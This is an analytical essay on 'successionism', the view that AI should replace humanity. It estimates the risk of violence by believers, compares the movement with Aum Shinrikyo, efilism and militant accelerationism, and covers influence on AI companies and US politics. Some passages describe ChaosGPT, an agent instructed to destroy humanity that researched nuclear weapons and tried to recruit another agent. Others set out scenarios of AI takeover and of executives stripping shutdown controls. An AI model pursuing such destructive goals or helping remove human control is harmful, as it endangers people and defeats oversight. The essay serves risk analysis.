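Successionism most resembles cathartic utopianism, because it also expects something better to follow the human world. But Kallenborn and Ackerman consider cathartic utopians dangerous only when they believe they must cause the destruction themselves. Those who expect outside forces to do it are generally content to prepare and wait. Successionists think a better world will come from building the AI, which doesn't require a catastrophe, and killing everyone beforehand would leave nobody to build it. If the AI could already run its own factories and power stations, it would have little need for help from human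 terrorists.

There may be a dangerous period when someone believes that an AI is ready to take over and that people are holding it back. Some AI safety researchers take this motive seriously. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how a few people with AI assistants might kill nearly everyone, and lists a fresh start in which AI replaces humans as one possible motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that many groups may want to release AIs from human control because they believe in accelerating technology or think AIs deserve the same freedoms as people.

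These worries are reasonable, but they are inferences from what people have said they would accept. The closest thing to an actual attempt is ChaosGPT, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also describes. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project turned the model into an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity", among other goals. The agent gathered research on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets. The project was probably a prank and did no known harm, but repeating it with a much more capable agent would be reckless.

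Ordinary violence requires a much weaker motive than trying to cause human extinction. Someone who would never want humanity dead might still shoot a senator out of anger or to become famous. So the fact that few ideologies could unite a group behind extinction does not protect against a lone gunman.

### Capability and access

A small attack with a gun or a firebomb takes no special skill, but lack of capability is a major barrier to destroying humanity. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider engineered disease, nuclear war and rogue superintelligence, and conclude that each would require expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organization, even one with government backing. They judge the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm to be "extremely low" in the near to medium term.

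Their assessment of AI is out of date. In 2023 they put the immediate risk from a terrorist with a superintelligence at zero, because nobody had built one. AI systems have since become far better at scientific work, so an attacker would need less expertise than before, but would still need materials, equipment, time and secrecy. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI will reinforce existing trends, including attacks by people acting alone, more than it will create new kinds of terrorism. It also predicts that governments will use AI to get better at catching terrorists, with some loss of privacy.

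A successionist might work where extremely dangerous technology is being built, which an animal rights extremist, for example, seldom does. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that if building a superintelligence takes an enormous data center, outsiders can't easily get access to one, but a radicalized computer scientist who already has access becomes a significant threat. People from leading AI companies have attended Faggella's meetings, though nothing suggests that any of them was planning to cause harm, and many may not have agreed with him.

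That access also gives them more to lose. A believer skilled enough to work at a leading laboratory would lose their career, and probably their freedom, by attacking someone.

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe an easier way to endanger humanity, which is to attack other people's efforts to prevent a catastrophe. They call this an "existential spoiler", and their main example is a terrorist who sabotages a mission to deflect an asteroid. For a successionist, the equivalent might be an attack on a summit where governments were negotiating limits on superintelligence. This would take little more than ordinary terrorist capabilities, so it fits the movement's aims and means better than mass murder does. But it would probably fail, because a spoiler works only when there is no time to try again, and governments can hold another summit.

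### Aum Shinrikyo, lone attackers and efilists

Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example of an apocalyptic group that organized mass killing. It began as a religious organization under Shoko Asahara, who immersed himself in apocalyptic literature and came to believe that Aum had to set off the coming catastrophe. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, the group turned to violence after failing to win election to Japan's parliament, and then sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a device for causing earthquakes. In March 1995 it killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway and injured thousands.

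Aum had money, scientists and years to work, but the group still fell far short of its ambitions. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that Aum's biological weapons program failed. This is good evidence that such weapons were hard to develop in the 1990s, but weaker evidence that they are hard to develop today.

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002) describes Aum as a textbook case of apocalyptic belief combined with "a charismatic leader fixated on enemies". Successionists hold a version of this belief, since they expect the human era to give way to something greater. Like Aum, they attract people with scientific training. But nobody, including Faggella, can order them to carry out an attack. They don't live together, surrender their property to a leader or cut themselves off from their families. They do have opponents, but they mostly just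 insult them on social media.

Even in Aum's case, the beliefs don't fully explain the attack. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members afterward and concluded that they had expected to survive an apocalypse and rebuild the world, which is very different from wanting everyone dead. *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism* criticizes researchers for assuming that apocalyptic belief always comes first in a believer's life and controls the rest of it. Many people expect the end of the world and still live ordinary lives. According to the Canadian report, only a small fraction of the groups it considered had the potential to be violent.

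Because successionists are so loosely organized, militant accelerationism is a better guide to how they might attack, but a bad guide to how often. Cooter reports in *When the Means are the End* that lone attackers committed 76 percent of criminal militant accelerationist events since 2011. In one exception, two men from the anti-government Boogaloo movement attacked security officers outside a federal building in 2020. Acting alone helps attackers because fewer people know about the plan, weapons for one person are easier to obtain quietly, and the idea that anyone could be a terrorist frightens the public.

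The 76 percent figure suggests that if a leaderless movement produces violence, the attacker will probably be alone, and that breaking up an organization won't prevent the attack. It doesn't mean that 76 percent of militant accelerationists are attackers, or that successionists who keep to themselves are dangerous.

Cooter also explains that these attackers become radicalized through contact with others, even when they act alone. Their online communities feed despair and groom young members for violence. They honor successful killers as "Saints" and share memes about them. Successionists also gather online with no one to vet newcomers, but their heroes are computer scientists, and their mood is closer to excitement than to despair.

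In *The Accelerationist Events Dataset*, Stewart and Doty analyze 265 cases of far-right militant accelerationism and its forerunners between 1990 and November 2023, or about eight a year. That rate would produce around 32 cases in four years. The successionists' clean record is short, but it is long enough to rule out a similar rate.

Efilism may be the fairest comparison, because it is also a small, mostly online movement that would accept the end of humanity. It is somewhat more than a decade old and has produced one well-known attack, the Palm Springs bombing, which suggests a rate of a little under 0.1 attacks a year. That estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because few people would have heard of efilism without the bombing, and similar movements that never hurt anyone tend to go unnoticed.

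We can combine this with the successionists' own record. Suppose that before looking at the record we expected 0.1 attacks a year, with lower rates more likely than higher ones. (In technical terms, this is an exponential prior with a mean of 1/10.) Each clean year adds one to the denominator, so after four of them the expected rate is

$$\frac{1}{10+4} \approx 0.07 \text{ attacks a year}$$

or one every 14 years. The 95 percent limit falls from 0.75 a year to about 0.21, and the chance of at least one attack in the next year comes out at just under 7 percent. Most of the reassurance comes from the comparison, because the four clean years alone moved the estimate only from 0.10 to 0.07. Someone who started from a more violent movement would get a higher answer.

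### Four scenarios

Violence would most likely come from a lone attacker. The person would probably have other problems, as many lone attackers do, and might have picked up the idea from a blog or a chatbot rather than from anyone who had thought it through. The target could be a politician who wanted to restrict AI or a laboratory that the attacker believed was enslaving its models. Successionism might be one grievance among several, and investigators could easily disagree about whether to count it as one.

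Attacks on AI's critics mostly overlap with this scenario, since the attacker would probably be alone. Campaigners and academics speak in public and seldom have guards, so an attacker could reach them fairly easily. The motive is weak at present, because critics haven't stopped the companies and killing a critic would gain a believer nothing. Retaliation seems more plausible than an unprovoked attack. In the war that de Garis forecasts, violence begins with the assassination of company heads and arson at robot factories, which makes those who want to build godlike machines more determined. If an anti-AI extremist did kill a well-known executive, an admirer of the executive might look for someone to punish, but that admirer might have no opinion on whether AI should replace humanity.

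A ban or a long pause on advanced AI would change the likelihood of violence more than anything else. Believers could no longer rely on companies to build the successor for them, and moderate supporters might leave while the angriest stayed. Critch and Tsimerman describe a similar process in a fictional robotics company in conflict with its government. Employees loyal to the state resign, and those who remain become steadily more hostile to it. In a real case, Aum gave up on lawful politics after its election defeat and turned to violence, including gas attacks, although many parties lose elections without becoming violent.

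Even under a ban on AI research, successionists would have better options than terrorism. They could move to a country that allowed the research, build AI in secret or campaign for repeal. Killing officials wouldn't get them the computer chips they need. An organized violent group would be more likely if the ban were worldwide, looked permanent and came with raids and surveillance of people who had only written essays. Saiya's *Confronting Apocalyptic Terrorism* compares France and Japan and argues that repression tends to perpetuate apocalyptic terrorism. A comparison of two countries with such different enemies can't establish a general law, but the argument is a good reason to enforce a ban against the research rather than the believers.

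An attempt at mass killing is the least likely of the four scenarios and by far the worst. It would require someone to want it, to have unusual skills or access, and to keep the plan secret for a long time. The usual way of estimating rare disasters, fitting statistical models to past events, doesn't help much here because successionists have committed no deadly attacks. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard used the death tolls of more than 13,000 deadly terrorist attacks to estimate the likelihood of one as deadly as September 11. Their estimates for a 40-year period ranged from about 11 to 35 percent depending on the model, according to a published *Discussion* of their paper (2013).

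Even a tiny chance that successionists kill everyone could matter more than the risk of smaller attacks. If that chance were one in a million each year, the expected toll would be more than 8,000 deaths a year, far more than shootings could plausibly cause. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so the figure is only illustrative. Still, the calculation gives AI companies a reason to guard against insiders of any philosophy.

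### Telling a plot from a repugnant opinion

The Counter Extremism Project advises analysts who study anti-tech threats to look for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement toward action. These signs apply equally well to people who want AI to replace humanity. Someone who says that humanity deserves to be replaced is expressing an opinion, but if that person starts gathering information on a regulator's home address and daily routine, buys weapons and says goodbye to friends, the police should act even if they don't know the person's views on AI.

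The xAI employee who said he would trust a superintelligence to exterminate people expressed a view most readers will find appalling, but he named no victim and proposed to do nothing himself. The document that Moreno-Gama allegedly carried listed names and addresses, which would have been just as alarming if its author had wanted AI to replace humanity.

Attackers are so rare that screening people by their opinions is a bad way to find them. Suppose there are 5,000 successionists and one of them will attack somebody next year. A method that wrongly flagged only 5 percent of the harmless people would produce about 250 false suspects, and it might miss the attacker. No known method of screening people's posts is close to that accurate.

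Some changes in the movement as a whole would also be warning signs. Successionists might begin to praise an attacker, as militant accelerationists do, or a leader might emerge who demanded obedience and told followers to break with their families. Another sign would be a shift from arguing that succession is good to arguing that particular people must be removed. In an AI laboratory, the warning sign would be an attempt to get around the controls on a powerful model. An employee's open statement that such a model would make a worthy successor is not a warning sign if the employee follows the rules.

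### The estimate

The comparison with efilism gave a chance of just under 7 percent for the next year. Successionists have less reason than efilists to attack anyone, since they like where technology is heading, and this lowers the figure. The publicity of late 2026 may have brought in new and less stable supporters, which raises it a little. These estimates for 2027 cover the whole world and count attacks and serious plots in which successionism was part of the reason:

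| Scenario | Chance in 2027 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker, any target | About 4% | Moderate |
| Attack on a critic or regulator of AI (mostly included above) | About 2% | Low |
| Organized violent group | Below 0.5%, but perhaps 5% over the five years after a lasting worldwide ban | Low |
| Attempt at mass killing | Below 0.1% | Low |

The chance of any such attack or plot is about 5 percent, though anything from 1 to 10 percent would be reasonable. If that yearly rate held, the chance over five years would be a little over one in five. Credible threats are probably about twice as likely as attacks, though few would become public. These figures are judgments, and another careful person could halve or double them. We can be fairly confident that 2027 will pass without a successionist attack, but forecasts that extend past a ban or the arrival of superintelligence deserve little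 confidence.

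## What harm could the movement do without violence?

Many critics of successionism worry less about attacks than about what believers might do at work. Someone who would welcome humanity's replacement could build or fund a dangerous AI, release it too early, or lobby against rules that would stop it, possibly without breaking any law. Bucar (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, argues that tech leaders' beliefs about where history is going are shaping AI out of public view. Musk's company SpaceX sold shares to the public in June partly on the claim that superintelligence is close, and Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, asks why anyone is betting the economy on "cult-like beliefs". Most of the buyers presumably wanted a profit, though, so the sale is better evidence of investors' interest in superintelligence than in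 succession.

Torres expects humans to die out soon after posthumans of any kind take over. If that is right, the danger comes from building the successor, and the builder's attitude toward extinction matters much less.

For the belief itself to do harm, five things have to be true:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Someone thinks AI should replace humanity | Documented |
| That person can influence an important decision about AI | Documented for a few people, most of them anonymous |
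| The belief changes the decision | Conjecture, apart from one indirect case |
| The decision makes a dangerous AI more likely, or brings it sooner | Plausible, but depends on what rivals do |
| The AI kills or disempowers people | Conjecture, and experts disagree about the odds |

Critics usually document the first two steps and infer the rest. The inference is weakest at the third step, because a company could employ a hundred successionists and still make the same products.

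### Decisions inside AI companies

There is evidence that people close to technical and release decisions believe that AI should replace humanity, or something similar, but no such decision is publicly known to have depended on this belief.

The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record, described two of them to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. One man told her at a workshop that he worried "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running the show. Another, whom she called very influential, said he cared more about what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than about what happens to humans next year. Sun doesn't think these views are common at AI companies. She also didn't mention anything either man had done because of them, so we can't tell whether any product would have been different without these two men.

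She does suggest how beliefs might matter. Very few people can build the most advanced AI, so their preferences matter unusually much, and fashions among them affect what talented young people work on. "Doomer" has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley, and she thinks it puts some of these young people off careful work. Technical safety research seems to suffer less, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. The stigma could do real damage, because a company with fewer cautious people will probably catch fewer problems. But someone who sneers at doomers doesn't necessarily want AI to replace humans, and may just want a cure for cancer quickly.

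In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a newsletter version of her Vox story, Sigal Samuel calls successionism "highly influential". But attendance at a symposium and friendly posts about e/acc don't show that anyone's decisions changed. Garry Tan's investment in Verdon's company is stronger evidence of influence, but backing startups is his job, and a more efficient computer could attract investors who had never heard of e/acc. The xAI employee's case is slight evidence against influence, since he was out of the company soon after he publicly defended extinction.

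It is also uncertain whether successionist belief influences people's work on AI or results from it. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit describes the belief as one way people who already build AI can feel better about it. If he is right, we would expect to find successionists in AI companies even if the belief had never changed a decision. One reader objected in the comments that people also reach the view by reasoning about consciousness and value. Kulveit replied that close to zero philosophers endorse the forms he discusses, and guessed that careful reasoning explains little of their spread. Neither of them had data. A belief adopted after taking the job could still matter if it kept someone from resigning, though companies can usually replace one person who resigns.

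The nearest thing to a documented effect of successionism is that it may have sped up AI, mainly by alarming a wealthy opponent. Teslo notes that Musk's interest in AI began as a way to fight Larry Page's successionism, and Musk has given their quarrel as a reason for helping to found OpenAI in 2015. The company later released ChatGPT. This account is Musk's own, and the other founders had reasons unrelated to Page.

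### E/acc's rise and fall in politics

E/acc has had a more visible effect on politics than on products. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists AI safety among e/acc's chief adversaries, although both founders repeatedly said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare. Bayeslord called reliability engineering "valuable work" and added that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". E/acc opposed slowing AI development out of fear, so it also opposed most proposals to regulate AI.

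404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes Andreessen's 2023 manifesto as formalizing a position that e/acc's online supporters had already popularized. In July 2024, Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Donald Trump, whose platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Andreessen's firm and Tan's Y Combinator had both opposed the bill.

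Andreessen and Horowitz's endorsement of Trump doesn't seem to have come from wanting AI to replace humans. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes the podcast on which they explained it. They complained that Biden wouldn't meet them and that his officials were hostile to cryptocurrency. Horowitz praised Trump for saying that AI is "very scary" but that America has to beat China. He also mocked regulators for worrying about sentient models when nobody had built anything "on the way to sentience". Someone who hoped that a conscious successor was about to arrive would be unlikely to say that. Techdirt concludes that the two men mostly wanted access and power.

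The alliance began to hurt the industry. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. By June 2026, the administration had put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. According to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), executives told Politico that this improvised approach was worse than anything Biden had proposed. Companies that had wanted the government to leave AI alone were asking for formal rules.

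But "decel president" is an exaggeration. In September 2026 Trump rejected an international slowdown, and his officials attacked effective altruism as dangerous and un-American. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, attribute the administration's resistance to regulation to fears of losing ground to China and of causing a fall in a stock market that AI shares had lifted. Trump was restricting particular companies while resisting rules for all companies, which neither e/acc nor its opponents wanted.

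The industry also tried to shape Congress through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections so long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the aim was to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed them. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each to the main network, Leading the Future, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) doesn't include succession in its summary of the network's beliefs, which are that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects big established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override the states.

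It went badly. By late October the groups were changing tactics in the face of a bipartisan backlash, as Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, and so did their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, a rival group, called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. (One of its founders is Brad Carson, who had told Faggella's symposium that AI should remain a tool.)

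White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted crypto and AI groups together and found that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to have a result. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing campaigns and $28.3 million on the winning ones. White's follow-up, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), notes that their side won every race in which its victory was never in doubt.

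Among groups focused on AI, the industry's opponents also spent more. According to Gage, independent spending on the races came to $44.4 million from groups that favored safety rules or attacked the industry, and $27.9 million from groups opposed to regulation. The second figure is well below what Leading the Future had received from its main donors. Voters also voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers.

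The musician Grimes anticipated some of this in 2023, when she told e/acc's founders, "You are freaking people out," and warned that they were making people agitate for regulation. Voters in 2026 had many other reasons to want regulation, including jobs, electricity bills and water, so e/acc was only a small part of the cause.

This record shows that accelerationists influenced politics, but not that they made a catastrophe more likely. To have done that, they would need to have blocked a rule that would have prevented one. SB 1047 is perhaps the best candidate, but whether it would have prevented a future disaster is guesswork, and the governor signed a milder AI safety law a year after vetoing it.

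### Five ways AI could kill nearly everyone

A few believers might try to misuse AI deliberately. Critch and Tsimerman help put this danger in proportion by sorting every possible "omnicide", an event that kills all or almost all humans, into five categories. An omnicide is either unintentional or intended by a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or an AI. An event that fits several categories goes into the first that applies, in that order.

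If a government sets out to destroy an enemy's army and the war kills nearly everyone, Critch and Tsimerman count that as intentional, even though the government didn't mean to kill everybody. The law similarly treats a shooting as murder when the bullet hits the wrong person.

The wish for AI to replace humans appears as a motive in only one category, small groups of individuals, alongside three others: revenge for humanity's crimes, ending human suffering, and the pleasure of ultimate power. But someone who welcomed replacement could contribute to the outcomes in other categories without intending to kill anyone. In the story that illustrates unintentional omnicide, robots become friends and coworkers, win legal rights, and take over most jobs and then politics. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, farmland disappears, and most of the remaining humans starve. A successionist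 might support nearly every step, and so might many people who have never thought about succession. In the story about an AI with its own intent to kill, a minority of humans accept two AI systems as their government and fight on the winning side of a war, but the victorious AIs later kill them too.

These stories show how such things could happen but include no probabilities. The taxonomy also leaves out extinction through falling birth rates, which Shiller, the most careful successionist, recommends.

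The best-known attempt to use AI against humanity is still ChaosGPT, a 2023 agent instructed to destroy it. An anonymous user built the agent with Auto-GPT, a program that runs a language model in a loop. Each time through the loop, the model wrote a plan, chose an action such as a web search, and read the result. ChaosGPT researched nuclear weapons, posted tweets, and tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused. Twitter suspended its account, and it achieved nothing. Its other goals, which included global dominance and immortality, seem unlike Faggella's, and there is no sign that the user wanted a worthy successor.

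In 2023, ChaosGPT's incompetence was reassuring. Agents at the time lost track of their plans, repeated themselves and got stuck. Today's agents can finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams. Safety therefore depends much more on models refusing destructive requests, companies noticing misuse, and the physical difficulty of causing so much destruction.

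### Would rivalry lead to the same choices?

One reply to the critics is that companies and countries would race to build AI even if nobody wanted it to replace humanity, because companies want customers and investors and governments don't want to fall behind. White's 2023 essay *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, makes a version of this argument about e/acc, calling the philosophy a thin veneer over "the industry's same old impulses". She thinks e/acc is better suited to justifying the choices of the wealthy afterward than to influencing important decisions.

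Musk's career supports her view. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful models, and in the same month he incorporated xAI to build one. He used to fear that humanity was a bootloader for AI and now sounds more cheerful about the idea, but he has been building AI throughout. He is only one person, but it is hard to find a decision of his that changed along with his tone.

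Competition between AI developers also limits how much harm one believer can do. Suppose a safety team wants to hold back a model for three months, and a successionist executive overrules it. If a competitor would have released an equally dangerous model after one month, the executive has brought the danger forward by only one month. If the competitor would have taken a year, the executive has brought it forward by the full three months.

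But the reply is overstated if it means that beliefs never matter. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months, citing worries about misuse at the time. Commercial pressure was much weaker then, but this is still a documented case of a belief about AI changing a release decision. Nobody has documented a similar case for successionism.

Successionist belief and commercial rivalry would both lead a company to rush, so haste doesn't show which is responsible. Their effects should differ more over whether people keep control of AI. Customers will pay for an AI that follows instructions and lets its owner switch it off, so a company that only wanted money would usually keep those features. A successionist might think it wrong to keep a superior mind under control, and remove those features even if doing so lost money.

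An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 5 percent of executives are successionists. A successionist would approve a rushed release 90 percent of the time, and an ordinary competitive executive would do so 80 percent of the time. If an executive approves one, the chance that they are a successionist rises from 5 percent to only 5.6 percent. Now suppose 20 percent of successionists would remove a control that customers wanted, but only 1 percent of other executives would. An executive who did this would have a 51 percent chance of being a successionist.

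Good evidence would therefore include a decision that hurt the company commercially, along with a memo or message from the time giving succession as a reason. Testimony from colleagues who argued against the decision would help. So would finding that teams run by successionists consistently weakened human control while similar teams didn't, or that a policy changed back once the successionist behind it left. The decision-maker should also have held the belief before making the decision, because otherwise Kulveit's explanation would fit just as well. Most of this evidence would be in private messages, so its absence from the public record is only mildly reassuring. Lawsuits, whistleblowers and outside auditors might make some of it public.

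### Should we call it violence?

Some people think that endangering everyone counts as violence, even when it is done from a desk. This view has a respectable precedent in the work of the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who proposed in 1969 that violence exists wherever people fall short of what they could have been for avoidable reasons. A society that lets people die of a curable disease is then violent even if nobody attacks them. Galtung called this structural violence. On that view, it would be bizarre to call a man with a firebomb violent but an executive who knowingly risked eight billion lives peaceful.

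The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in the 1980s that such a wide definition lumps together things that have different causes and need different remedies. That is a serious problem here because police can arrest someone who is gathering weapons, but they can't do much about a bad decision to release an AI system, which calls for testing, inspection, liability and sometimes a ban. Including product launches in a count of violent incidents would also make the count useless for deciding who needs a bodyguard.

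Anyone can also use the wide definition. Andreessen has already likened delaying AI to murder. If his opponents call building it murder, each side will have described the other as killers, and some listener may conclude that force is self-defense. Readers of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* disagreed about this kind of language. One thought that even "stop trying to murder our children, you sick freaks" might have a place in public debate, and another warned that blunt, catchy phrases polarize people. The first reader is right that politeness can hide what is at stake. But most people who build AI are not trying to murder anyone's children, and the accusation gives them an easy reason to stop listening.

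Releasing an AI in order to kill people is violence. Someone who expects the AI to kill people and doesn't mind, but isn't aiming for that, is harder to classify. English courts allow a jury to find that a defendant intended a death if the defendant knew it was virtually certain to follow from their actions. If an engineer switched on a system while practically sure that it would kill everyone, that could fairly be called violence. An engineer who thought the chance was 10 percent would not meet the courts' test for intent.

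"Reckless" describes that engineer better. The law punishes people who knowingly take unjustifiable risks with others' lives, such as drunk drivers and factory owners who lock the fire exits, even if they didn't intend to kill anyone. The same standard would apply equally whether the engineer took the risk for money, for national pride or to create a worthy successor to humanity.
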